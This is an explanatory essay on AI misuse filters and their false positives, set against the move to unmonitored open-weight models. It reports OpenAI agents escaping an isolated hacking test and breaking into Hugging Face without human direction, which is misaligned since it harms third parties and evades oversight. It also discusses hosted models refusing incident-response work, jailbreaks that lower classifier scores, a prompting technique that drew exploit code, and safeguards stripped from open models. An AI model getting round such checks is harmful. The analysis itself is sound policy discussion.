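# False positives in AI misuse enforcement and the move to unmonitored models

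## How hosted AI services detect and block misuse

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI let the public use their strongest large language models only over the internet. Users send requests to the company's servers, which run the model and return an answer. A model offered this way is called a *hosted model*, and the company offering it, the provider, can filter requests and answers, keep records, and cut off customers. Providers use these controls against misuse such as computer intrusion and the making of biological weapons, but the controls also stop legitimate work. Misuse is hard to separate from legitimate work in computer security because much of the field is *dual use*, meaning useful to both attackers and defenders. Anthropic gives the example of scanning code for vulnerabilities, which defenders do to find their own weak points but which can also be the first step of an attack.

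People disagree about how providers should handle misuse. Some think providers should block widely and accept that this will hinder some honest users. Others think providers should stop blocking defenders, and a third group thinks they should check who users are and loosen the filters for those who pass. A practical worry is that someone whose work keeps getting blocked can download a model and run it privately, where no provider sees the requests. Assessing these arguments requires knowing what the controls consist of and what counts as a mistake in them.

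### The path of a single request

Suppose a system administrator finds several hundred failed logins in a server's log, then a successful one from the same address, then a command that nobody at the firm remembers typing. The administrator pastes the lines into a chat with a hosted model and asks what happened.

The first control is the model itself, which developers train to decline some requests. A *refusal* here comes from the model alone, not from any other system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of test prompts built to get past safeguards and obtain forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because those prompts are hostile, the figures do not measure how often the model refuses honest administrators. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also trained Astra so that it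 can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests when they come from users flagged as potentially high risk.

A question about what some log lines mean should easily pass this first control. The next control is a *classifier*, a separate automated system that scores requests or answers and can block them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a September version of the company's strongest line of general-use models, describes a two-stage design. First, a probe, which is a detector that works on the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while it processes text), screens all traffic and escalates anything it flags as related to cybersecurity. A second language model, trained for this task, then scores the escalated conversation, and its result and the probe's together determine whether to block. To train this second model, Anthropic collected forbidden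 exchanges, added variants that imitate known kinds of attack on the filters, and weighted the collection toward long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

The administrator's log lines are about an intrusion, so the probe will very likely escalate them. The outcome then depends on how well the classifier distinguishes reading about an attack from preparing one. The administrator's own wording may not decide it, because the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, and a log of a break-in contains the intruder's commands. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that material the user never typed can trigger a block.

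If the classifier fires, the administrator usually still gets an answer. As a *fallback*, Anthropic's apps re-run the request on a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity) and label the reply with that model's name. Opus 4.8 may read a log perfectly well, but it has its own safeguards, which may also block the request. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and switching back can set off the same filter again because the log lines are still in the conversation. Software developers who reach the model through Anthropic's programming interface (the API) get a fallback only if they set one up.

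The filter removes almost all of the model's capability for the work it catches. In Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, the classifiers fired so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly as Opus 4.8 would have. The underlying model still has the ability. Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same parameters as Fable 5.1 but looser filters, and Anthropic gives it only to customers it has vetted, an arrangement known as *verified access*. Anthropic kept this pairing in the current versions, which it released in November with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

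Administrators who let the model act on a server can run into another kind of check. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its authority. In ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, the monitor may pause the task and prompt the user to review the step. In the API, the task stops. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to security.

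Some controls operate after the conversation has ended. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists analysis of past use for patterns of misuse among the company's defences, and OpenAI likewise lists "offline detection". This analysis requires records. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of equal or greater capability, for this purpose and not for training. Some customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing. OpenAI's developer guide *Cybersecurity checks* describes additional request-level blocks for these customers, presumably to compensate in part for the missing records.

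The last control applies to the account. Anthropic warns users whose prompts appear to break its rules, and bans accounts for repeated violations, among other grounds. It can also put a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity while the members' own accounts remain in good standing. Users can appeal. If suspicious activity in a customer's API traffic exceeds OpenAI's thresholds, the customer may lose access to the most cyber-capable models for up to seven days while the company reviews the case. A business that sends OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users risks losing access only for the user in question, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, everyone at the business risks losing access, so the administrator with the log could be locked out because of what a colleague did.

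An account's standing also affects the earlier layers, so two people can send the same words and get different treatment. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it distrusts, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "account trust signals" as one way the company tries to block fewer legitimate requests.

### Four categories of security work

Policy determines what the classifiers should block. Anthropic's policy for Claude Fable 5, published in July 2026, sorts security work into four categories.

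| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; malware development; sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing exploits; moving from one compromised machine to the next | Block until better controls can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction out of caution |
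| Benign use | Log analysis and incident response; network administration; installing patches | Allow |

Anthropic classifies skills by how much they help attackers compared with defenders, but admits that this does not divide the field cleanly. Defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as getting past antivirus software, and the company prohibits them anyway because they do so much damage in real attacks. In the high-risk category, the activity alone does not show whether a use is legitimate. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a client's systems to find weak points, and its steps look like those of a real attack. It differs from an attack in who does the work and with whose permission, and the classifier cannot check the contract that grants that permission.

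The administrator's request is log analysis, which belongs in the benign category, but an ordinary investigation of one incident can leave that category within a few minutes without any change of purpose. If the administrator next asks whether the intruder could have reached the customer database from that server, the conversation comes close to lateral movement, which is high-risk. If the administrator then wants to repeat the break-in to confirm the vulnerability, that is exploitation.

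The blocked categories have also changed. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began allowing all users to search source code for vulnerabilities but continued to block the same search in compiled binaries (programs in the form a machine runs), reasoning that attackers more often work without the source. The July list includes reverse engineering of malware among the benign uses, yet Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October, warns that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis for unverified users. Either the policy changed or the filter doesn't match it. All users can still triage security alerts, which is close to what the administrator wants.

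### Two meanings of "false positive"

The usual complaint about these filters is that they produce false positives, but providers and users mean different things by the term. Providers mean a departure from their policy. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content that is out of scope, meaning outside what the company considers potentially harmful. Users mean any block on work they had every right to do.

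Whether a block counts as an error can depend on whose standard is applied. Suppose a penetration tester with a signed contract asks Fable 5 for help getting from one of the client's machines to another, and the filter blocks the request. The filter worked by Anthropic's standard, since the company intends to block this category for everyone without verified access. The tester could agree on all the facts and still consider the block an error because it stopped lawful, paid, useful work. If the filter instead blocked a network administrator who wanted to configure a firewall, that would be an error by either standard.

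Some requests fall between these cases. The provider believes they are probably harmless but blocks them on purpose, as a *safety margin*. Anthropic has been inconsistent about whether these blocks are false positives. In July it counted them as such, describing false positives as "genuinely benign prompts being blocked". The September system card defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which could exclude deliberate blocks on harmless requests. A reported false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose idea of legitimate work it uses.

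### Two error rates

People also confuse the *false positive rate*, the share of legitimate requests that the filter blocks, with the *false discovery rate*, the share of blocked requests that were legitimate. Both rates have the same numerator, the number of legitimate requests blocked, but their denominators differ greatly when misuse is rare.

If 100 of 1,000,000 requests are malicious, a filter that catches 95 percent of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of legitimate ones would flag 95 malicious requests and about 5,000 legitimate ones. Its false positive rate, the share of legitimate requests it flags, would be 0.5 percent, but its false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, would be about 98 percent. The provider could truthfully report that 199 in 200 legitimate requests pass without trouble, even though an analyst reviewing the flagged requests would find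 only about one malicious request in every 54.

In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are malicious, *t* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the false positive rate, then

false discovery rate = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *tp*].

The result in the example is due almost entirely to the base rate, *p*. If 10,000 of the million requests were malicious instead of 100, the same filter would have a false discovery rate of about 34 percent. With only 100 malicious requests, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,500 legitimate requests if at least half of its flags were to be correct.

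An average over all traffic can also hide large differences between groups of users. People who ask about recipes or tax returns will hardly ever trigger a cybersecurity filter. If all 5,000 false flags fell on 20,000 legitimate requests about security, a quarter of those requests would be blocked, but the overall false positive rate would still be 0.5 percent.

Both rates depend on which meaning of "false positive" is used. Suppose that 2,000 of the million requests come from authorised penetration testers, and that the filter blocks 95 percent of these too, as its makers intend. The provider counts those 1,900 blocks as correct, so the false discovery rate falls to about 71 percent. If they are counted as errors, as the testers would count them, the rate is about 99 percent.

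### Models outside a provider's control

Almost all of these controls depend on requests passing through the provider's servers. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run on their own machines. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer can publish a filter with the weights, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it. Monitoring and enforcing usage rules require a central point that traffic passes through, which open-weight models generally lack. The developer also cannot recall a model after people have downloaded it. When OpenAI found that an April 2025 update to its hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, it restored the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people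 were downloading more than three million times a month.

Trained refusals are the exception because they are part of the weights, but the new owner can remove them with further training. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have been further trained specifically to disable their safeguards. An open-weight model altered so that it no longer refuses is called an *uncensored model*.

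If the administrator runs a downloaded model on the firm's own hardware, no outside provider receives the log lines. No classifier scores them unless the firm installs one, and no provider can switch the administrator to a weaker model or suspend an account. The model is then *unmonitored*, meaning that no provider sees the requests. An open-weight model can still be monitored if a company hosts it for customers, because that company can filter and log their requests just as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

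## The case for blocking more than is strictly harmful

Wrongly blocking a penetration tester wastes some of that person's time and perhaps leaves them with a weaker model's answer. Letting through someone who plans to break into a hospital's network may do far more harm, and the provider cannot take the help back. People who favour wide blocking argue from this difference. If one successful attack does as much harm as 10,000 needless blocks, a provider that wrongly blocks 5,000 requests to stop one attack has prevented more harm than it caused, even though 5,000 of its 5,001 blocks were mistakes. On this view, a very high false discovery rate is normal for a good filter when attacks are rare and very harmful.

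Anthropic has made this case in a series of posts about Fable 5. Its argument depends on the model giving attackers something they can't get elsewhere. If a free tool would work just as well, a block prevents little harm, however bad the attack. In August, Anthropic wrote that its assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious actor in biology abilities unavailable anywhere else. The fallback reduces the burden on honest users who are blocked, and at launch Anthropic called it "a far better experience than an outright refusal". OpenAI similarly accepts that its checks will sometimes interrupt honest users.

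Supporters of wide blocking doubt that a filter could avoid most needless blocks by reading requests more carefully, because attackers present themselves as defenders. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign of 2025, the attackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests. In biology, too, legitimate research can resemble dangerous work. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic argues that sophisticated actors know how to exploit this resemblance to pass off dangerous work as ordinary research. It cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

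A filter that passed every request with a plausible story attached would probably stop mainly careless misusers. A provider could respond by blocking the whole activity, but it could instead find out who the user is.

### How the safety margin works

Wide blocking also guards against the filter's mistakes. Anthropic explained how in the June post announcing Fable 5's return to service, using a diagram that orders requests from benign to harmful. In an invented example, a classifier scores each request from 0 (plainly harmless) to 100 (plainly dangerous). Building a chain of exploits scores about 90, and ambiguous work, such as hunting for vulnerabilities, scores 60 or more. If the scores were perfect, the provider could block everything from 60 up and allow the rest.

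Because the scores are imperfect, Anthropic puts the boundary lower, say at 45. The band between 45 and 60 is the safety margin. For Fable 5, the company made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch, so a request now has to look very clearly safe to get through. In this example, the boundary might be at 25.

The margin matters most when someone finds a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. Suppose a certain wording takes 30 points off the score of any request. A request for a working exploit that should score 85 now scores 55. It would pass if the boundary were at 60, but the filter still blocks it if the boundary is at 25. A request that should score 50 now scores 20 and gets through, but it lay inside the margin and was probably harmless.

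Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, and on 30 June it considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then to be minor. A wording that took off 70 points would defeat even the wide margin. Anthropic calls such a jailbreak narrow if it unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, and universal if it unlocks a whole class of them.

In its July policy for Fable 5, Anthropic says the margin overlaps considerably with the low-risk dual-use category and extends into the benign one. If the filter blocks someone who is debugging a program or installing patches, Anthropic considers the margin a likely cause. The company expected these blocks to frustrate users. In the month before launch, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the problem, and it still chose the widest margin it had ever used.

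Testers found the resulting safeguards hard to beat. One outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful single requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Anthropic reports that the model complied with none of them. An outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, got further. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team (specialists who attack systems to test them). Davies said a few hours of work had produced a jailbreak for single questions, and that two more days had extended it to some tasks in which the model takes several malicious actions in a row. All these testers faced the safeguards as a whole, including the wide margin, so their results cannot show how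 much of the protection came from the margin rather than from a better classifier or the model's own refusals.

### The June 2026 export controls

Three days after launch, the US government forced Fable 5 offline over a behaviour that Anthropic places inside the safety margin.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. SiliconANGLE, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the finding. David Sacks, co-chair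 of the president's council of science and technology advisers, later said the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to patch or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined.

On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic says the letter imposing the controls gave no specific details of the security concern, and the government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the order most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows the department to tell a company privately that it needs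 a licence. The article calls the order's breadth unprecedented.

Anthropic complied but objected that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Over the next two weeks it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would also flag more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

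During the review, Anthropic also tested whether weaker models could do the same things. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much less capable model.

This finding weakens the case for the new block, because an attacker blocked by Fable 5 could have got the same result from a model already on the market, while the additional false alarms affected ordinary programmers. The block is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own policy. In July, Anthropic wrote that when many widely available models can find a vulnerability, it is beneficial to let Fable find and fix it. The company's draft severity scale, published with the policy, rates a jailbreak as merely informational if it gives an attacker nothing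 beyond existing tools.

On 12 June, nobody had finished studying the technique, so it was reasonable to worry that the same wording might later uncover flaws that only Fable 5 can find. That worry is a less persuasive defence of the block after Anthropic's review, which found that the technique exposed no abilities unique to its strongest models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also reports that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

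The episode shows that providers are under pressure to block more, for reasons that have little to do with the merits of any particular block. Anthropic lost its best product for nearly three weeks over one missed case, in the month it filed to go public, whereas no government punishes a false alarm. Since the order was secret, other providers cannot tell how small a lapse would bring another order, and blocking more is an easy precaution. Complaints about false alarms can even help a company in this position. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic cited users' complaints that the safeguards were too broad as a sign of how strong they were.

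A company that argues for wide blocking has to describe its model as dangerous, which can attract government attention. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus as saying that Anthropic had supplied the legal grounds for the order through its own publicity.

Users can push back, though with less force. At launch, Fable 5 had a safeguard that weakened its answers to some requests about developing advanced AI without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers protested within hours, and that by the next day Anthropic had apologised and decided to make the safeguard visible. The company did not say it would restrict fewer requests, and its spokesperson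 warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

### Biology as a test of whether a wide margin is temporary

Blocking harmless queries as a precaution is easier to defend if it is temporary, and biology provides the best evidence that it can be. Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5. Even people who wanted help interpreting a lab result could be switched to a weaker model.

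Earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic said at launch that it was no longer certain this was enough, partly because models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test it cited, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used to carry gene therapies into cells. Models of Fable 5's class beat sophisticated models built for work on proteins, without specific training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

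On 7 August, about two months after launch, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, spelled out the benign uses, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data based on those rules. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. Everyday questions about health and education now mostly get through, and clinicians get more help. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback, and Anthropic concedes that the model is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

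If the new classifier catches everything harmful or dual-use that the original filter caught, the figure also implies that at least 85 of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch came from requests that Anthropic did not consider harmful or dual-use. The original filter's false discovery rate would then be at least 85 percent by the company's own standard.

That calculation assumes the new classifier misses no more attacks than the old one, and Anthropic has not published the figure needed to check this. It wrote only that it had verified that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Fallbacks could have dropped by 85 percent because retraining made the classifier better at distinguishing a patient's question from a weapon-maker's, so that it blocks fewer honest people without missing more attacks. Alternatively, the company may have moved the boundary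 to let more of everything through. Anthropic describes some of both. It says the classifier is better at recognizing subtle differences, and its diagram shows the boundary shifting toward the harmful end.

Anthropic may have good reason not to publish a miss rate, because attackers could use it to estimate their chances. But it did publish a success rate for the classifier that blocked Amazon's technique. Publishing a comparison of how many harmful requests the old and new biology filters missed on the same private test set would reveal little to attackers and would largely answer the objection. The August update shows that Anthropic will narrow a very wide margin within about two months, but not how much more misuse, if any, the new filter misses.

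In cybersecurity, Anthropic has refined its filters, but each more capable model gives it a new reason for caution. It said it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, released in September, because the model was better at hacking, although it also said the filters produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2's safeguards blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic calls them as strong as before. Someone who needs the newest model for security work may therefore face a wide margin indefinitely, even if the margin for each model is temporary.

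### Whether blocking makes release possible

Anthropic also argues that a wide margin lets people have a model sooner. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, its first model of this strength, only to selected defenders and infrastructure companies. It said it hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. When Fable 5 came out two months later, Anthropic said it had tuned the filters conservatively in order to release the model "both safely and quickly". The company estimated that holding the model back until the biology safeguards were much better would have delayed general access by weeks or months. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) likewise said that Fable's strong safeguards allow the company to make it available to all users.

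Compared with not releasing the model, a wide margin leaves hardly anyone worse off. People who write software or analyse company accounts got a better model in June. A penetration tester whose requests fell back to Opus 4.8 had the same help as the day before. But that comparison is convenient for Anthropic. If it had launched on the same day with a narrower margin, the tester would have gained too, at some additional risk to everyone else. Anthropic sets its own standard for release, so when it says it could not have released the model without a wide margin, it means it would not have been willing to.

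There is now some evidence that Anthropic means this. In an essay on 30 November, Amodei wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, pushing back some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The essay also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) explains that this delay applies to the pretraining of the company's next model and is mainly meant to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment.

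The pause makes it more believable that Anthropic would have held back Fable 5 in June, and it suggests that a wide margin cannot make up for every weakness in a filter. In June the company launched with an imprecise filter by blocking more, but in November it chose to wait. Amodei did not say in his statement whether the classifiers were missing too many attacks or blocking too much honest work. If they were missing attacks, Anthropic evidently did not think widening the margin again would be enough. If they were blocking too much honest work, then even Anthropic considers some level of overblocking too high for a release.

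## The case that overblocking weakens defenders

Critics of wide blocking argue that a needless block can be a large loss in computer security, because the person blocked may be trying to stop an attack. Supporters treat it as a small loss, usually some wasted time or a weaker answer. The critics also think that strict filters mostly slow down the people they are supposed to protect, because attackers ignore usage policies.

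Katie Moussouris made this case in early July 2026, just after Fable 5 returned with a stricter classifier. She runs Luta Security, which helps organisations manage vulnerabilities, and founded Microsoft's first bug bounty programme. Anthropic had acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris replies that these tasks are "the daily work of defense". A programmer who fixes a bug may be fixing a vulnerability that an attacker would have used, even if nobody involved considers it security work. Moussouris calls the new filters "friendly fire" and warns that every American AI developer is now under pressure to adopt similar ones to avoid export controls of its own.

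Moussouris compares the filters to two earlier attempts to control dual-use technology. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so browsers and web services shipped with weak ciphers, and attackers stole data easily. She later served on the US delegation that renegotiated controls on intrusion software under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of arms and dual-use goods. As first written, those controls would have required export licences for the urgent information sharing that incident response depends on.

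The encryption comparison is loose, since encryption mainly protects people, whereas a model that can write exploits helps both attackers and defenders. The Wassenaar case is closer, because rules aimed at attackers' tools would also have restricted defenders, who handle the same material. The remedy was to renegotiate the rules. Moussouris wants something similar for AI. She would remove the safeguards most likely to obstruct defenders and those that seriously increase computing costs, and keep the others.

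### The Hugging Face incident response

Within two weeks, the critics could cite a real incident. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and datasets, suffered an intrusion that OpenAI later traced to its own models. The models had escaped from an isolated test of their hacking ability and were looking for a way to solve the test. They acted without human direction, and their activity lasted from 9 to 13 July.

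Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a correlation between several alerts exposed the break-in. The company then had to work out what the agent had done. While stopping the intrusion, its staff recovered logs from an outside server that the agent had been using as a base. Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters. Schneier (2026) reprints the timeline's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

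The log was long and misleading. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training institute SANS, says it mixed events with the agent's monologues and with benchmark code that looked like rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence). Hugging Face wanted language models to read the whole log, reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the agent had touched, extract traces that would help detect the same intruder elsewhere, and separate real damage from decoys.

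The team started with hosted models, using commercial APIs. The work required sending the models large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code, along with traces of the channels the agent used to control the machines it had taken over. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

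The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, and ran it on Hugging Face's own hardware. The agent had split and encrypted many of its payloads, and the team deciphered most of them with the help of open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2. Hugging Face says its AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days. The company also sees a benefit in the fact that no attacker data or credentials left its environment during this work, although the failed attempts had presumably already sent some of this material to an outside provider.

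### Which models refused, and how much

The disclosure did not name the hosted models. On 24 July, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind the hack* (James, 2026) identified them as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus, and the technical timeline confirmed this three days later. According to the timeline, as quoted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), the two models "refused a large part of that work".

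The models did some of the work, which several retellings omit. For example, *The HuggingFace Hack*, Robinson's analysis for the security services company LRQA, says the models refused "any cybersecurity related queries". It is also unclear which control stopped the other requests. Hugging Face wrote in one place that guardrails blocked its requests and in another that the models refused, which could mean a classifier, the models' own training or both.

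These blocks were clearly false positives by the user's standard. They also look like errors by Anthropic's standard, since its July policy for Fable 5 classifies this kind of work as benign, though the company might attribute them to its safety margin. But some of the team's questions may have fallen into a riskier category, for example if the team asked where the agent could have gone next.

Opus's refusals matter because Fable 5 falls back to an Opus model when a request is blocked. The fallback's weaker answer is supposed to make Fable's blocks tolerable, but for much of this work Hugging Face could not get even that answer.

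Hugging Face has an interest in the story, since its business depends on open models and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, had already opposed restricting them. But the refusals are easy to believe, because Anthropic had said two weeks earlier that its filters would catch more harmless work.

The company advised defenders to choose and vet, before an incident, a capable model that they can run on their own infrastructure, so that they avoid being locked out and keep sensitive data in-house. Four days later, Boudier (2026) published *Be Ready Before the Attack*, a guide to setting up such a model, on the Hugging Face site. The disclosure also states that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and the company said it was sharing its experience with the providers.

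*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model to battle* (Forlini, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, cited the case as a reason not to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble. In the same article, Delangue calls proprietary American models dangerous to use for defence against an attack, a considerably stronger claim than his company made in its disclosure.

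### How lopsided the restrictions are

Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, generalised from the case. It uses the term "safety penalty" for the burden on defenders when a model won't unscramble a piece of malware or explain a working exploit, and an analyst has to do the work by hand. Defenders have to work with such material because understanding an attack means reading what the attacker wrote. Attackers can avoid the penalty by downloading a model with few restrictions, such as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, or by using an uncensored one.

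Overblocking hurts defenders most during an incident. On an ordinary day, an analyst whose question is blocked can rephrase it or wait until tomorrow, but during an incident the intruder keeps working in the meantime. The intruding agent at Hugging Face averaged about 160 actions an hour over four and a half days. On Saturday 11 July it reached about 320 an hour, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

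Delangue also worries that a provider will flag a defender's account in the middle of an attack, though he doesn't say that this happened to Hugging Face. If a company suddenly sends thousands of exploit payloads through an API, an automated check may mistake it for an attacker. OpenAI's rules allow restrictions of up to seven days, which could outlast the emergency.

How unfair overblocking is to defenders depends on how far open-weight models trail the best hosted ones. If they are far behind, the filters deprive attackers of something they cannot replace, as supporters of wide blocking intend. If they are close behind, attackers and defenders who switch to them both lose little. Cisco Talos believes open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, and argues that defenders increasingly put up with restrictions without getting a better model in return. That gives defenders a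 good reason to switch, but it also means the restrictions do less damage to those who can.

The evidence from July suggests a modest gap. Forlini's article on the Chinese model cites a *Business Insider* report that GLM-5.2 was on a par with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. If so, Hugging Face had a model about as capable as Fable 5's fallback model, without the refusals. Any attacker could have downloaded the same model, and neither side would have had full use of Fable 5.

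The critics' argument is then largely about preparation. An attacker chooses when to begin and can test the tools beforehand, whereas a defender may learn that a model will refuse their requests only when someone is already inside the network. This argument is narrower than the claim that filters block defenders but not attackers, though it is harder to rebut. Lee's advice for SANS is that "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is," and Hugging Face also advises having a model ready in advance.

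Moussouris also argues that defenders should use the strongest models available to find vulnerabilities before attackers do, because a filter that makes a vulnerability harder to find doesn't remove it. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, agrees, and reports in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026) that both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol balked at a security review of his team's software. The argument is strongest where software owners can fix flaws quickly. If they patch slowly, a model that finds vulnerabilities for everyone may help attackers more than defenders, since an attacker needs only one unpatched vulnerability.

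In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), Ng points out that a closed model carried out the Hugging Face attack, other closed models failed to help with the defence, and an open model did help. He compares a model to a hammer, which can be made only so safe, and would put more weight on responsible use than on making the tool safe. He still accepts refusals of some requests, such as those for detailed directions for hurting someone.

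Ng's sequence of events is right, but supporters of wide blocking could also cite the attack. OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' refusals for the test, so the break-in shows what strong models can do when those safeguards are weak. Ng's case rests on the response to the attack, when safeguards got in the way of the people cleaning up.

### Whether the delay did harm

Cisco Talos says that having to switch models delayed Hugging Face's response, but neither its account nor Hugging Face's disclosure includes a figure for the delay. The published dates still put an upper limit on the harm the delay could have done.

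The refusals can hardly have given the agent more than a few extra hours. Its last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, and on Thursday 16 July Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The staff recovered the agent's logs while they were forcing it out, so most of the analysis probably took place when the intrusion was ending or over. Lee and Delangue both describe the refusals as a problem in the middle of an incident, and the team may have tried hosted models on other records a little earlier, but the agent gained far more time by going undetected from Thursday 9 July until the following week. The company lists better alerting among its fixes, so that a serious signal now reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

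A delay in the analysis could still have done damage after the agent was gone. Until the team knew which credentials the agent had touched, it could not be sure it had revoked them all, and someone could have kept using a stolen one. Nothing in the disclosure or the timeline's summary suggests that this happened. The only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets that appear connected to the test it was trying to solve. The team switched to GLM-5.2 before the disclosure on Thursday, so the refusals probably delayed the analysis by less than three days, and possibly by only an hour or two.

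Part of the recovery may not have depended on the analysis. Lee reports that the team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it couldn't tell stray benchmark code from real rootkits. He recommends rebuilding over reconstructing an attack path that the agent may have partly invented. A company that rebuilds this way needs the log mainly to trace credentials and find out what data the intruder saw.

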